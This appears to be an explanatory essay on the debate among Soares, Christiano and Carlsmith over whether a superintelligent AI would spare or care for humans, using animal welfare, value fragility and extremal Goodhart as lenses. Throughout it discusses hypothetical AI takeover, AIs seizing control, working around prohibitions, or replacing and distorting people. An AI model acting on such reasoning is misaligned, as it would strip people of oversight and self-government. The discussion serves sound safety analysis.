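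- An AI might grant people's wishes, and only the most careful people would manage to use the wishes without ruining themselves. It would also have to decide what to do for a baby, who has no view about whether to grow up.
- It might care about an idealized version of a human being. Oliver Habryka, who also took part in the discussion, speculates that a language model's ideal human might be a mind that was much better than real people at producing internet text.
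- It might care equally about everyone who could exist. People who are already alive would then get no special treatment, and it might replace them with others.
- It might want to improve people. Soares says he might pay five dollars to give all fish what they want, but not if he could spend the same five dollars on helping them grow into creatures that understood friendship.

He expects that people who met a young alien civilization would also try to teach it about friendship rather than simply fulfil its desires. He therefore doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense, which undermines the claim that anyone has seen such kindness arise even once. The fish also show that an agent will pass up a good deed, even one that needs very few resources, if it can use those resources for something it likes slightly better.

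*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page in the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice. Most motives that could produce that behavior wouldn't lead it to set aside resources for people.

Christiano replied that ordinary people who are trying to help someone will try something else if that person hates the idea. People can easily tell an AI that they don't want it to kill them, so it doesn't have to work out what they would want after ideal reflection. Soares answered that people might agree to each step of a long series of changes and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Many teenagers, for instance, might commit themselves permanently to a foolish philosophy if they could. Someone else pointed out that a helper who worried about this could just leave people alone.

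Christiano's reply is convincing for an agent that cares what people want, because their wish to stay alive is easy to discover. It is less convincing for an agent that cares about an idealized human or about everyone who could exist, because such an agent may have no reason to ask living people what they want. Soares became somewhat more open to the possibility that an AI would distort people rather than kill them. He wasn't sure he should be more than 90% confident in his overall view.

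### How people treat animals

People have great power over animals, which can rarely repay them or retaliate, but many people sincerely care about animals. Americans spent about $152 billion on their pets in 2024, about half a percent of the US economy. Governments and communities protect about 17% of the world's land, partly for the sake of its wildlife.

People also slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, mostly chickens, and probably catch more than a trillion wild fish. By one common estimate, about three-quarters of farmed land animals live in factory farms. In a conventional American battery cage, a hen has less floor space than a sheet of office paper.

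Charities that help farmed animals receive perhaps $200–300 million a year, or two to three millionths of a world economy of about $110 trillion. This fits Christiano's estimate that people would spend more than a millionth of their resources on weak agents, but it has not come close to ending factory farming. Sparing the animals would cost people far more than a few millionths, since meat sales alone are very roughly 1% of the world economy. If Christiano is right that sparing people would take no more than a billionth of an AI's resources, the AI could be less kind than humans are and still let them live.

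Christiano also claims that people won't kill animals for arbitrarily insignificant reasons. The record on this is mixed. The egg industry kills about 7 billion male chicks a year soon after they hatch, because they don't lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. Machines can now identify male embryos before they hatch, for a cent or two per egg sold. Germany and France have banned the killing, but most countries haven't. Campaigners have had more success with cages. About 40% of American laying hens were cage-free by 2024, up from less than 10% in 2014.

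*AI and animal welfare*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people set aside concern for animals when it conflicts with things they care about more, such as profit. Its author would rather use AI to make animal farming obsolete than try to persuade AI companies to care. That would remove the reason for the cruelty, but also for keeping most of the animals. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. Soares notes in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the remaining horses are there because some people enjoy having them around.

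Even well-loved animals often don't get what they want. Owners neuter their dogs, and breeders have given pugs such flat faces that many struggle to breathe. An AI as fond of people as people are of pugs might keep some humans safe and well fed, and breed their descendants to suit its own taste. This supports Soares's view that affection for weak creatures can be real but not the kind they would choose.

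### How exact do an agent's values have to be?

Soares's doubts about near misses draw on Yudkowsky's older claim that human value is fragile. As Carlsmith explains in *An even deeper atheism*, Yudkowsky argued that losing just one dimension of human value could make the whole future worthless. For example, an agent with every human value except a dislike of boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever.

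A toy model shows when this happens. Suppose a good life requires both comfort and company, and its value is √(comfort × company). An agent has 100 units of effort to divide between them:

- If it gives them equal weight, it spends 50 on each, and the life is worth 50.
- If it gives comfort nine times the weight, by maximizing comfort^0.9 × company^0.1, it spends 90 on comfort and 10 on company. The life is worth √900 = 30.
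- If it doesn't care about company at all, it spends 100 on comfort, and the life is worth 0.

The agent with the wrong weights still provides a life 60% as good as the best one. With 1,000 units of effort, it would provide a life worth 300, which is far better than anything available before. The agent that ignores company provides nothing of value no matter how much effort it spends. Fragility therefore depends on the kind of mistake. Carlsmith cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples all involve rather specific kinds of small difference.

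A harmless mistake in what an agent values can become disastrous as the agent grows more powerful. Suppose an agent wants people to have company, but counts a lifelike robot as company. It will introduce people to one another while that costs less than making robots, but once it can make robots cheaply, it will provide only robots. Writers on AI safety call this problem extremal Goodhart. Two standards that agree about familiar options can disagree completely about the best option in a much larger set. Carlsmith says this is the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility, but he doesn't consider it airtight.

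The argument also seems to apply to people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or with happy lives inside a simulation. By Yudkowsky's standard, these futures would be nearly worthless. If every small difference in values were disastrous, nobody could trust anyone else with great power, or even themselves after reading a book that changed them slightly. Carlsmith thinks many people would do far better than a paperclip maximizer. That is a good reason to doubt that every small difference is disastrous, although AI systems may differ from people much more than people differ from one another.

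In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that an agent with slightly wrong long-term goals would create a nearly worthless world if it pursued them hard enough. He argues that developers can instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, and he thinks such an AI could be safe even with stranger motives. Suppose one AI insists on honesty and another on "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but not in every imaginable case. The second AI is just as safe if the two standards also match in the situations it actually encounters. It uses schmonesty to reject certain actions rather than trying to be as schmonest as possible. Similarly, a program can recognize photographs of cats reliably even if the image it would rate most catlike looks bizarre.

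If Carlsmith is right, people could get good results from an AI that wasn't humane, as long as it kept following instructions and the instructions were good. Like Byrnes, he warns that an AI with a strong goal may look for ways around its prohibitions, and he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AI with alien motives to obey them. He also quotes a recent comment in which Yudkowsky says he and Soares don't press the fragility argument very hard in their book, because current methods are too crude to get an AI's values that close to right.

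### Survival, a good life and a good long-term future

People who disagree about how humane an AI must be may be thinking of different outcomes:

| Outcome | How much the agent must care | What it must care about |
|---|---|---|
| Existing people survive | More than it would gain by killing them, perhaps a billionth of its resources or less, but far more during a conflict | Keeping these particular people alive |
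| Existing people live well | Only slightly more | What they want, including their freedom to refuse its help |
| The long-term future is good | Enough to decide how it uses most of its resources, unless it leaves people in control | Everything that makes a future worthwhile, or people's right to decide for themselves |

Giving everyone alive today a good life would not take much more energy than keeping them alive, and a trillionth of the Sun's output would be plenty. But an agent would have to understand people well to give them good lives. It could keep them alive without that understanding, as a bad zoo does with its animals.

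How kind the agent is matters much more for the long-term future. Suppose an AI takes over a galaxy of 100 billion stars like the Sun and sets aside a trillionth of their output for people. People would receive a tenth of one star's output, which is more than 200 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Eight billion people could live in luxury on that. But their descendants might otherwise have spread through the whole galaxy, and the AI would use almost all of it for something else.

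Soares cares most about this larger loss, and says it is why he hasn't thought much about whether an AI would leave people a small habitat. Christiano cares about it too, but he objects to confident claims that everyone would die in a takeover, because he thinks they are much harder to defend. Another commenter added that most people care far more about whether an AI will kill them and their families than about who controls distant galaxies.

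Even an AI with ideal values might take control if it could do so easily, because control would let it bring about more of what it valued. Carlsmith doubts that rule by a perfectly benevolent AI would clearly be the best outcome. If people should keep governing themselves, a superintelligence would have to be humane enough to let them make choices it considered mistakes.
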